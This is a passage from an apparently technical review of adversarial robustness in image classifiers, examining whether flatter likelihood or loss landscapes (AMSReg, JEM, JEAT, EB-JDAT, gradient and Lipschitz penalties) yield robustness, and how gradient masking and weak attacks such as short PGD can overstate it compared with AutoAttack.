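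On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues set the strength of AMSReg to μ = 1.0 and that of Jacobian regularisation to λ = 0.05. With these settings, AMSReg penalises a logit more than Jacobian regularisation does only if p_c² exceeds 0.05, which means a probability above 22%. On Fashion-MNIST, with μ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the threshold is 14%. For a confidently classified image, AMSReg therefore penalises the predicted class's logit up to 20 times as strongly on CIFAR-10 and up to 50 times on Fashion-MNIST, and penalises all the other logits less. The slope of log p(x) at such an image is nearly the slope of the predicted logit, which helps explain why AMSReg flattens the likelihood more.

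Neglecting the other logits can't fully explain why AMSReg is less robust than adversarial training, however. If it were the main problem, AMSReg should also be clearly less robust than Jacobian regularisation, which penalises all the logits. But the two are about equally robust, and both fall far behind adversarial training. Both penalties act only at clean images, which leaves the logits freer to steepen along the path of an attack.

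### Networks that also learn to model images

Grathwohl and colleagues changed the likelihood in a different way, by training a classifier to model the images as well as their labels. They call it a joint energy-based model, or JEM. Each update lowers the cross-entropy, raises the likelihood of training images and lowers the likelihood of artificial ones. A sampler produces the artificial images by repeatedly moving a starting image up the slope of log p(x) and adding a little noise, usually for 20 steps. This training reshapes the same function that Φ measures, but doesn't penalise steepness.

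Grathwohl and colleagues expected robustness because an adversarial example can be close to a real image and still lie where the model's density is low. Few such inputs appear in training, so a classifier's mistakes on them aren't surprising. They therefore also tried running the sampler for one or ten steps from each test image before classifying it. If an attack had moved the image to a less likely point, the sampler might undo the attack by moving the image back towards a more likely one.

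The evaluation of JEM used 300 CIFAR-10 images, attacked with 40 steps of PGD and 20 random restarts. JEM was noticeably more robust than a standard classifier even without extra sampling steps, and adding more steps increased its robustness further. The attacker could use gradients computed through the sampler, averaged over several runs because the sampler is random. Attacks without gradients did less damage than PGD, which is some evidence that the robustness didn't come merely from obscured gradients. JEM was still less robust than adversarially trained networks at many perturbation budgets.

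The results are much weaker at the usual budget of 8/255. Zhu and colleagues tested the published JEM network with 20 steps of PGD and measured 6.11% accuracy, against 92.90% on clean images. They also cite another group's implementation that reached 9.29%. The older IGEBM model kept 32.19% accuracy under the same attack but classified only 45.06% of clean images correctly.

Zhu and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training in a method they call joint energy adversarial training, or JEAT. It differs from ordinary adversarial training in two ways:

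- The attack raises only the joint energy E(x, y).
- The training loss is −log p(x, y), the sum of cross-entropy and −log p(x), both at the attacked image. As in JEM, a sampler supplies the artificial images needed to fit log p(x).

In plots of the joint energy around one CIFAR-10 image, the JEAT network had the flattest landscape, ahead of the adversarially trained network and one that used only the new attack. JEAT raised PGD accuracy from JEM's 6.11% to 30.55% but lowered clean accuracy to 85.16%. The comparison can't separate the effect of the flatter energy from that of training on attacked images, which JEM does not do.

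JEAT also provides a second case in which flatness and robustness come apart. Zhu and colleagues computed what they call the marginal Fisher score, the average over images of

½‖∇ₓE(x)‖² − tr(∇ₓ²E(x))

where the trace adds up the curvature of the energy over all pixel values. They use the score to judge how well a network models the data, but half of it is the squared slope of log p(x). The score was 23.08 for a standard network, 3.12 for an adversarially trained one, 1.44 for JEM and 0.15 for JEAT.

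They don't report the PGD accuracy of the adversarially trained network, but Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured 55.08% for PGD adversarial training with the same architecture, a WideResNet-28-10. By that figure, JEM and JEAT are less robust than adversarial training, even though their scores are lower. A steep energy with strong upward curvature can also have a low score, so the score doesn't measure flatness alone. Still, the pattern matches that of AMSReg.

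### Aligning clean and attacked images

Jiang and colleagues aimed directly at flatness along attack directions. They compared the energy of each CIFAR-10 image with that of its adversarial counterpart in six networks:

| Training | Mean energy difference | Variance | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.18 | 3.27 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.30 | 7.28% |
| SADAJEM | 2.66 | 3.83 | 43.64% |
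| PGD adversarial training | 1.46 | 0.83 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 0.45 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 0.31 | 66.12% |

SADAJEM is a later, more stable version of JEM, and EB-JDAT is the paper's own method. Unlike Φ, the mean energy difference ranks these networks in exactly the order of their robustness, even though they were trained differently.

Their histograms show the same trend. The energies of clean and attacked images overlap almost completely in adversarially trained networks, but only partly in JEM-style networks. JEM-style networks instead bring the energies of generated images closer to those of real ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that more overlap between the energies of clean and attacked images means more robustness.

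However, the histograms show the joint energy E(x, y), not the marginal energy that determines log p(x). An attack usually succeeds by lowering the correct logit, which raises the joint energy, so a small difference in joint energy partly reflects the attack's failure. Jiang and colleagues don't specify which energy they used to compute the differences in their table. If it is the joint energy, the perfect ranking is weaker evidence about the likelihood landscape than it seems.

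EB-JDAT turns the observation into a training objective. It models clean images, attacked images and labels together, splitting their joint log-probability into three terms:

log p(x, x̃, y) = log p(y | x̃, x) + log p(x̃ | x) + log p(x)

The classification term is cross-entropy, with x̃ denoting the attacked image. The term log p(x) is fitted with generated images, as in JEM. For the middle term, the method searches within the budget for an attacked image with high energy, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between its energy and that of the clean image:

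min over θ of the average of max over x̃ of [ E(x̃ | x) − E(x) ]

The search started from a perturbation of up to 8/255 and took five steps. EB-JDAT, built on SADAJEM, reached 90.37% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66.12% under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. The best of the nine adversarial training methods compared reached 55.52% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.57% for EB-JDAT and 30.93% for the best of the others. A method that trained on a million additional generated images reached 63.35% on CIFAR-10 and 35.65% on CIFAR-100.

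The ablation, which switches the terms off one at a time, is more relevant to the flatness hypothesis than these comparisons. Jiang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with a version of EB-JDAT built on JEM++, another improved JEM:

| Terms in training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 88.95% | 62.96% |
| Classification and energy alignment | 89.84% | 64.69% |
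| All three | 90.37% | 64.61% |

Aligning the energies added 1.7 percentage points of robust accuracy, and fitting log p(x) as well added nothing. The network trained on the classification term alone already scored more than seven points higher than the nine adversarial training methods, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as standard adversarial training. Most of the advantage must therefore come from something other than the alignment term, perhaps from how the method generates attacked images. The alignment term did make training more stable, since the run without it collapsed at epoch 41. That collapse may have kept the run's robust accuracy below what a full run would have reached.

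The absolute figures also need independent confirmation. The paper's introduction gives 68.76% as the CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, but the main results list that number under 20-step PGD. For the JEM++ version, accuracy was only 0.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, whereas eight of the nine other methods lost between 2 and 8 points. Jiang and colleagues did not adapt the standard attacks to the new defence.

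### Adding random flatness to adversarial training

If adversarial training already flattens the attack directions, one can ask what happens when training also flattens random ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, ran an experiment of this kind while studying how to update a defended network when new attacks appear. They added a penalty to PGD adversarial training, the average of

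‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂

where x′ is a copy of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. They didn't measure the likelihood, but the penalty limits how much it can change. The log-sum-exp can't change by more than the largest change in any single logit, and that is at most ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂. A small penalty therefore means a relative likelihood close to zero at noisy images.

They compared this with a penalty they call adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, which replaces the noisy image with the attacked image that has the largest logit distance. The table gives accuracies for WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10. StAdv distorts the image by shifting pixels slightly, and ReColor changes its colours. Neither attack was used in training. The average covers twelve attacks, including the one used in training.

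| Attack in training | Added penalty | Clean | Same attack | StAdv | ReColor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, budget 0.5 | None | 91.08% | 70.02% | 0.79% | 33.69% | 44.25% |
| | Gaussian noise | 86.89% | 68.19% | 16.54% | 58.32% | 49.33% |
| | Adversarial | 89.57% | 70.29% | 17.44% | 51.04% | 48.92% |
| l-infinity, budget 8/255 | None | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 56.27% | 48.66% |
| | Gaussian noise | 80.65% | 46.12% | 34.57% | 70.49% | 52.06% |
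| | Adversarial | 83.18% | 51.47% | 19.50% | 61.02% | 50.02% |

The noise penalty lowered accuracy under the attack used in training by 1.8 and 4.9 points, while the adversarial penalty raised it slightly. This fits the view of Lin and colleagues that flatness matters most in the directions an attack uses. But the noise penalty greatly improved accuracy under StAdv and ReColor, so flatness along random directions can also help, and it seems to help most against attacks that adversarial training has not prepared the network for.

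The strength of the noise may explain part of the drop in accuracy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 is 51 brightness steps per value and an l2 distance of about 11, or 22 times the l2 budget in training. The penalty would then train the network to give nearly the same logits to a clean image and a badly degraded one, which could easily lower its clean accuracy.

Dai and colleagues motivate these penalties with a theorem. If a loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate with the logits, the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the largest distances each attack can move the logits, plus a sampling error. A corollary bounds the gap between the clean loss and the loss under the worse of the two attacks in the same way. Both results limit only the differences between losses, so even a network with constant logits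 satisfies them.

Random noise did worse when Dai and colleagues added it later, while fine-tuning an already robust network on a new attack. They tested 144 pairs of old and new attacks on Imagenette and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood both attacks. Uniform noise lowered this accuracy for many pairs, whereas the adversarial penalty usually raised it, by as much as 8.66 points. They conclude that noise penalties tend to reduce robustness to the attacks used in training, and recommend them only for the initial training.

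## When a flat landscape does not mean a robust classifier

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the flattest networks were often not the most robust. The direction of the perturbations may explain part of this, but a flat network can lack robustness for other reasons too. It can flatten log p(x) merely by shrinking its logits, or be flat near an image but steep a little further away. A weak attack can also make a network look more robust than it is.

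### Dividing the logits by a constant

Scaling down all the logits, one way to lower the Jacobian penalty, flattens log p(x) but leaves every label and every adversarial example in place. To see how strong the effect can be, suppose an attack moves the cat photograph from logits of (4, 1, 0) for cat, dog and truck to logits of (2, 3, 0), and divide all the logits by 10:

| | Original network | Logits divided by 10 |
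|---|---|---|
| Logits, clean image | (4, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.1, 0) |
| Logits, attacked image | (2, 3, 0) | (0.2, 0.3, 0) |
| Label of the attacked image | Dog | Dog |
| Relative likelihood of the attacked image | −0.72 | −0.007 |
| Loss for "cat" on the clean image | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The drop in likelihood shrinks by a factor of 100, not 10. For small logits, the log-sum-exp is roughly a constant plus the mean of the logits plus half their variance. The two images have the same mean logit, so their log-sum-exps differ almost entirely because of the variance, which falls by a factor of 100.

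Dividing the logits by k limits the slope of log p(x) to 1/k times the slope of the steepest original logit. Editing only the last layer of Lin and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 could therefore give it a better Φ than their AMSReg network, but it would still misclassify the same adversarial images as before.

Unlike a logit shift, rescaling changes the cross-entropy, which rises from 0.07 to 0.88 on the clean image in the table. Training therefore discourages it, though a penalty on the slopes can outweigh this effect.

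A rough calculation indicates how far shrinking the logits could flatten log p(x). The example is a ten-class network whose logits sum to zero and whose correct logit is 20 above the other nine, which are equal. Dividing its logits by 9 makes log p(x) 20 times flatter, about as much as AMSReg did. The probability of the correct label falls from almost 100% to 51%, and the loss rises to 0.68. Cross-entropy penalises this but doesn't rule it out. Lin and colleagues report neither losses nor confidences, so it is unclear how much of the flattening in their tables comes from smaller logits. Rescaling can't be the only change, because it wouldn't move the decision boundaries, and DeepFool distances grew under Jacobian regularisation.

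One fix is to rescale each network's logits so that its average margin on the test images is 1 before computing Φ. Any constant factor in the logits then cancels. Dividing Φ by the average margin afterwards wouldn't quite work, because rescaling the logits also changes the class probabilities that weight the logit slopes.

Another option is to divide each image's margin by the l1 norm of the margin's slope, which gives, to first order, the l-infinity distance to the decision boundary. In the earlier example, with a margin of 2 and a slope of 0.025 for each of 3,072 pixel values, the distance is 2/76.8 = 0.026, or 6.6/255. Dividing the logits by 10 or shifting them doesn't change this distance. But it no longer involves the likelihood, and it still relies on the slope at the image.

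### A guarantee that holds only nearby

The slope at one point doesn't limit how steep the function becomes elsewhere within the perturbation budget. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) examined this problem for flatness in weight space instead, measuring how sharply the loss curves when the last layer's weights change.

Let φ(x) be the vector of m features that the last layer receives, and w the weight matrix that turns them into logits. Walter and colleagues define relative sharpness as the squared norm of w times the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to w. For cross-entropy on a single image, it equals

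κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σ_c p_c(1 − p_c)

A lower κ means a flatter loss. To connect it with attacks on the input, they write the features of the attacked image as φ(x) + ΔAφ(x), where A is an orthogonal matrix and Δ is a small number. The last layer is linear, so

w(φ(x) + ΔAφ(x)) = (w + ΔwA)φ(x)

The attack therefore has the same effect on the logits as a small change to the weights. If the loss is flat in weight space, it can't rise much. The theorem makes these assumptions:

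- Moving the input by an l2 distance of δ moves the features by at most Lδ.
- Inputs have length at most 1, and their feature vectors have length at least r.
- The weights w are at a minimum of the cross-entropy loss, which removes the first-order term.

With C classes, the loss then rises by at most

δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³CmL⁶/(24r³)

Lower sharpness shrinks only the first term. Even at κ = 0, the second term limits the guaranteed radius to (r/L)·(24τ/(CmL³))^(1/3), where τ is the largest acceptable rise in the loss. For ten classes, 512 features and τ = log 10, the radius is 0.22 if L and r are both 1, and 0.022 if both are 10. If we scale images so that an all-white one has length 1, the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows a step of length 0.031. The guaranteed radius can therefore be smaller than the usual budget even when the loss is perfectly flat. Walter and colleagues note that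 L is large in most realistic networks, and they don't present the bound as a practical guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that the loss is at a minimum for the individual image, so that its gradient vanishes, but training only minimises the average loss. With cross-entropy, this gradient vanishes only if the correct label has a probability of exactly 1, in which case κ is zero too. For a confidently classified image, the neglected first-order term and κ shrink at the same rate, so it isn't safe to ignore that term and keep κ.

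The guarantee extends no further because κ depends on the network's confidence, regardless of whether its prediction is correct. Walter and colleagues tracked κ during a ten-step PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. It peaked at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. The adversarial examples ended up in a flat region where the network was confidently wrong, which Walter and colleagues call the "uncanny valley".

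They also flattened the loss directly by multiplying the last layer's weights by up to 50. The loss then stayed nearly constant along the path of a weak attack up to a certain distance and rose abruptly beyond it. Images with lower κ had wider flat regions, but these were still too narrow to prevent a change of label. The flat regions were about 20 times wider in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 than in the standard network. Its Hessian trace was slightly higher, however, at 1.0 against 0.6, so flatness at the image didn't distinguish the robust network from the vulnerable one.

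This problem affects Φ less than it affects a measurement at a single point, because Φ includes points some distance from the image. But these points lie on random planes, and an attack path lies almost entirely outside those planes.

### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Walter and colleagues then multiplied the last layer's weights by 100, which leaves every predicted label unchanged. Accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 0% to 93%, the same as clean accuracy. Yet all the adversarial images computed for the original network also fooled the rescaled one. In this effect, called gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist but the attack can no longer find them by following the gradients.

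PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small gradients alone wouldn't stop it. The likely cause is rounding. Multiplying a margin of 2 by 100 gives 200, so a wrong label has a probability of about e^−200. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to exactly zero. The loss gradient also becomes zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. An attacker could restore the gradient by dividing the logits by 100 before computing the loss.

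The same rescaling flattens the loss around confidently classified images but makes log p(x) about 100 times steeper. It does not change the classifier's true robustness.

Masking has misled researchers repeatedly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masking, and the three researchers developed attacks to get around it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes their three categories:

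- Some defences include operations that have no useful derivative or are numerically unstable, so the gradients are wrong or missing.
- Some randomise the network or its input. Each attack step then follows a different noisy gradient, and the steps partly cancel.
- Some pass the input through a network many times, which makes the gradients explode or vanish.

According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong warning sign of gradient masking is that attacks without access to the network succeed where attacks with full access fail. Extra information shouldn't make an attacker weaker. Researchers later turned five such signs into a checklist, and many treated a defence that passed it as free of masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the five signs don't cover every case, so passing the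 checklist is only weak evidence that a defence is free of masking.

### AutoAttack and the five-step test

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to make such errors harder. It runs four attacks with fixed settings (APGD, targeted APGD, targeted FAB and Square) and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Targeted APGD uses a ratio of logit differences instead of cross-entropy. A constant that multiplies all the logits cancels out of this ratio, so scaling them by 100 wouldn't weaken the attack. Square needs no gradients, so gradient masking is much less likely to inflate the measured robustness.

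Croce and Hein applied the ensemble to more than 50 published models and, for all but one, measured lower accuracy than had been reported. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) reports that, among the 49 defences without randomness, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in 13 and by more than 30 in eight.

AutoAttack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites criticism that its perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. But it remains a standard test and is far stronger than the PGD attack that Lin and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, which took five steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Those steps add up to only 10/255 per pixel value, which leaves almost no room to recover from a misleading gradient. If such an attack starts at the clean image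 and the first step moves a value the wrong way, the other four can bring it to at most 6/255 from its original value in the right direction.

Even 50-step PGD can overstate a classifier's robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a new single-step method. At 8/255, the network's accuracy was 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

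A similar correction would change some of Lin and colleagues' conclusions but not the main one. Under their attack, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 46 points more accurate than the one with AMSReg. A stronger attack can only lower the AMSReg figure, so the order would reverse only if the adversarially trained model's accuracy fell by more than 46 points. AMSReg and Jacobian regularisation differed by less than four points in every setting, so a better test could easily reverse their order.

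AutoAttack results for Jacobian-regularised networks are hard to find. Jakubovitz and Giryes, Hoffman and colleagues, and Tsyganov and colleagues all used other attacks. The closest substitute is a recent study of networks trained with a penalty on the slope of the loss.

### Gradient penalties and adversarial training today

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained networks on clean images with the loss

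0.8·L + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇ₓL‖₁

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 accounts for the scaling of the pixel values. Apart from the weights, this is the first-order approximation to adversarial training that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived. The main network was a Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, trained on ImageNet. The table gives its accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at three budgets:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
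|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at 4/255 and took 63% as much time per batch. A stronger penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

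Gradient masking probably doesn't explain this result. The penalised network was 63.59% accurate on images that PGD had computed for the adversarially trained network, but only 54% accurate when attacked directly. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks made almost no difference.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a variant of ResNet-18 reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. Both figures were about seven points lower than under 50-step PGD with five restarts, where the network reached 46.66% and 48.85%. The penalised network was more accurate on clean images, at 77.74% against 69.81%. But the adversarial baseline was weak, scoring about 11 points below the average of the RobustBench models in Bunzel's compilation under the same attack. Many of those models are much larger, so the training method accounts for only part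 of the difference.

Earlier gradient penalties had done much worse, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace this largely to the activation function. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and passes positive ones through. The slope of a ReLU network jumps as the input crosses from one linear piece to another, so gradient descent may fail to reduce a penalty on it. They replaced ReLU in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, two smooth alternatives, and measured AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255:

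| Training | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 6.82% | 30.00% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | 31.60% | 32.64% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations improved the penalised network by more than 23 points but the adversarially trained one by less than two. ResNet-18 normally uses ReLU as well, so the regularisers in Lin and colleagues' comparison may have been at a similar disadvantage. However, those regularisers penalised the logits instead of the loss, so the benefit of smooth activations may not carry over to them.

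The remaining gap is direct evidence that flatness at the image isn't enough for robustness. On clean ImageNet images, the loss gradient averaged 0.31 in length in both robust Swin-B networks, one trained with a gradient penalty and the other adversarially, compared with 28.7 in the standard network. The largest curvature was also nearly the same in the two robust networks, at 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then moved each of 1,000 images towards an adversarial example. The slope and curvature rose faster in the penalised network, and its loss rose above the adversarially trained network's.

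This fits the accuracy gap, which grows with the budget from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255. Penalising the slope at attacked images instead of clean ones gave an accuracy of 56.49%, slightly above adversarial training. But that run only fine-tuned an adversarially trained network for one epoch, so little of its accuracy is due to the penalty.

A newer method, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), penalises a network's response along a few sensitive directions, which it recomputes at every training step without running an attack. For inputs of 784 values, the size of an MNIST digit, it uses a seven-dimensional subspace. Removing the part of an adversarial perturbation that lies in this subspace eliminates about two thirds of the perturbation's effect, whereas removing the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace changes almost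 nothing.

Training with this method takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. But the method derives its directions based on which units are active at the clean image, and large perturbations switch many units on or off. Multi-step adversarial training is substantially better at large perturbation budgets.

### Bounding the slope everywhere

A limit on the slope over the whole input space would avoid the problem of locality. If moving any input by an l2 distance of δ never changes the logits by more than Lδ, then no perturbation shorter than margin/(√2·L) can change the label. This guarantee holds exactly, whereas the corresponding formula for the Jacobian at a single image held only to first order. With L = 1 and a margin of 2, the radius is 1.41, and rescaling the logits doesn't change it. The guarantee also doesn't depend on any attack, so masking doesn't affect it.

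Limiting L, the Lipschitz constant, has drawbacks. Computing it exactly is intractable in general even for two-layer networks, and the network with the smallest L gives every input the same output. Khan and colleagues therefore combine a limit on L with a classifier that keeps a margin. An embedding network turns the image into a vector, which the classifier compares with learned examples of each class. If the classifier's label is stable within a distance R of the vector, and the embedding stretches distances near the image by at most a factor of L, the label is stable within R/L of the image.

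To limit L, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training images and penalise the embedding when it increases the distance between the clean and noisy image by more than the chosen factor. On MNIST, the combined model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD with perturbations of up to 0.20, while the models without the constraint lost almost all their accuracy. They still describe adversarial training as the most effective defence in practice, though it takes more computation and gives no formal guarantee.

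Their own training doesn't give one either, because it checks the limit only at random points near the training images. For example, a linear embedding of CIFAR-10 images could stretch one direction tenfold and ignore all the others. Random noise lies mostly in those other directions, so its typical stretch is 10/55, or about 0.18. With a limit of L = 1, fewer than one noise sample in ten million would reveal a violation, but an attacker who follows the gradient would find the steep direction immediately.
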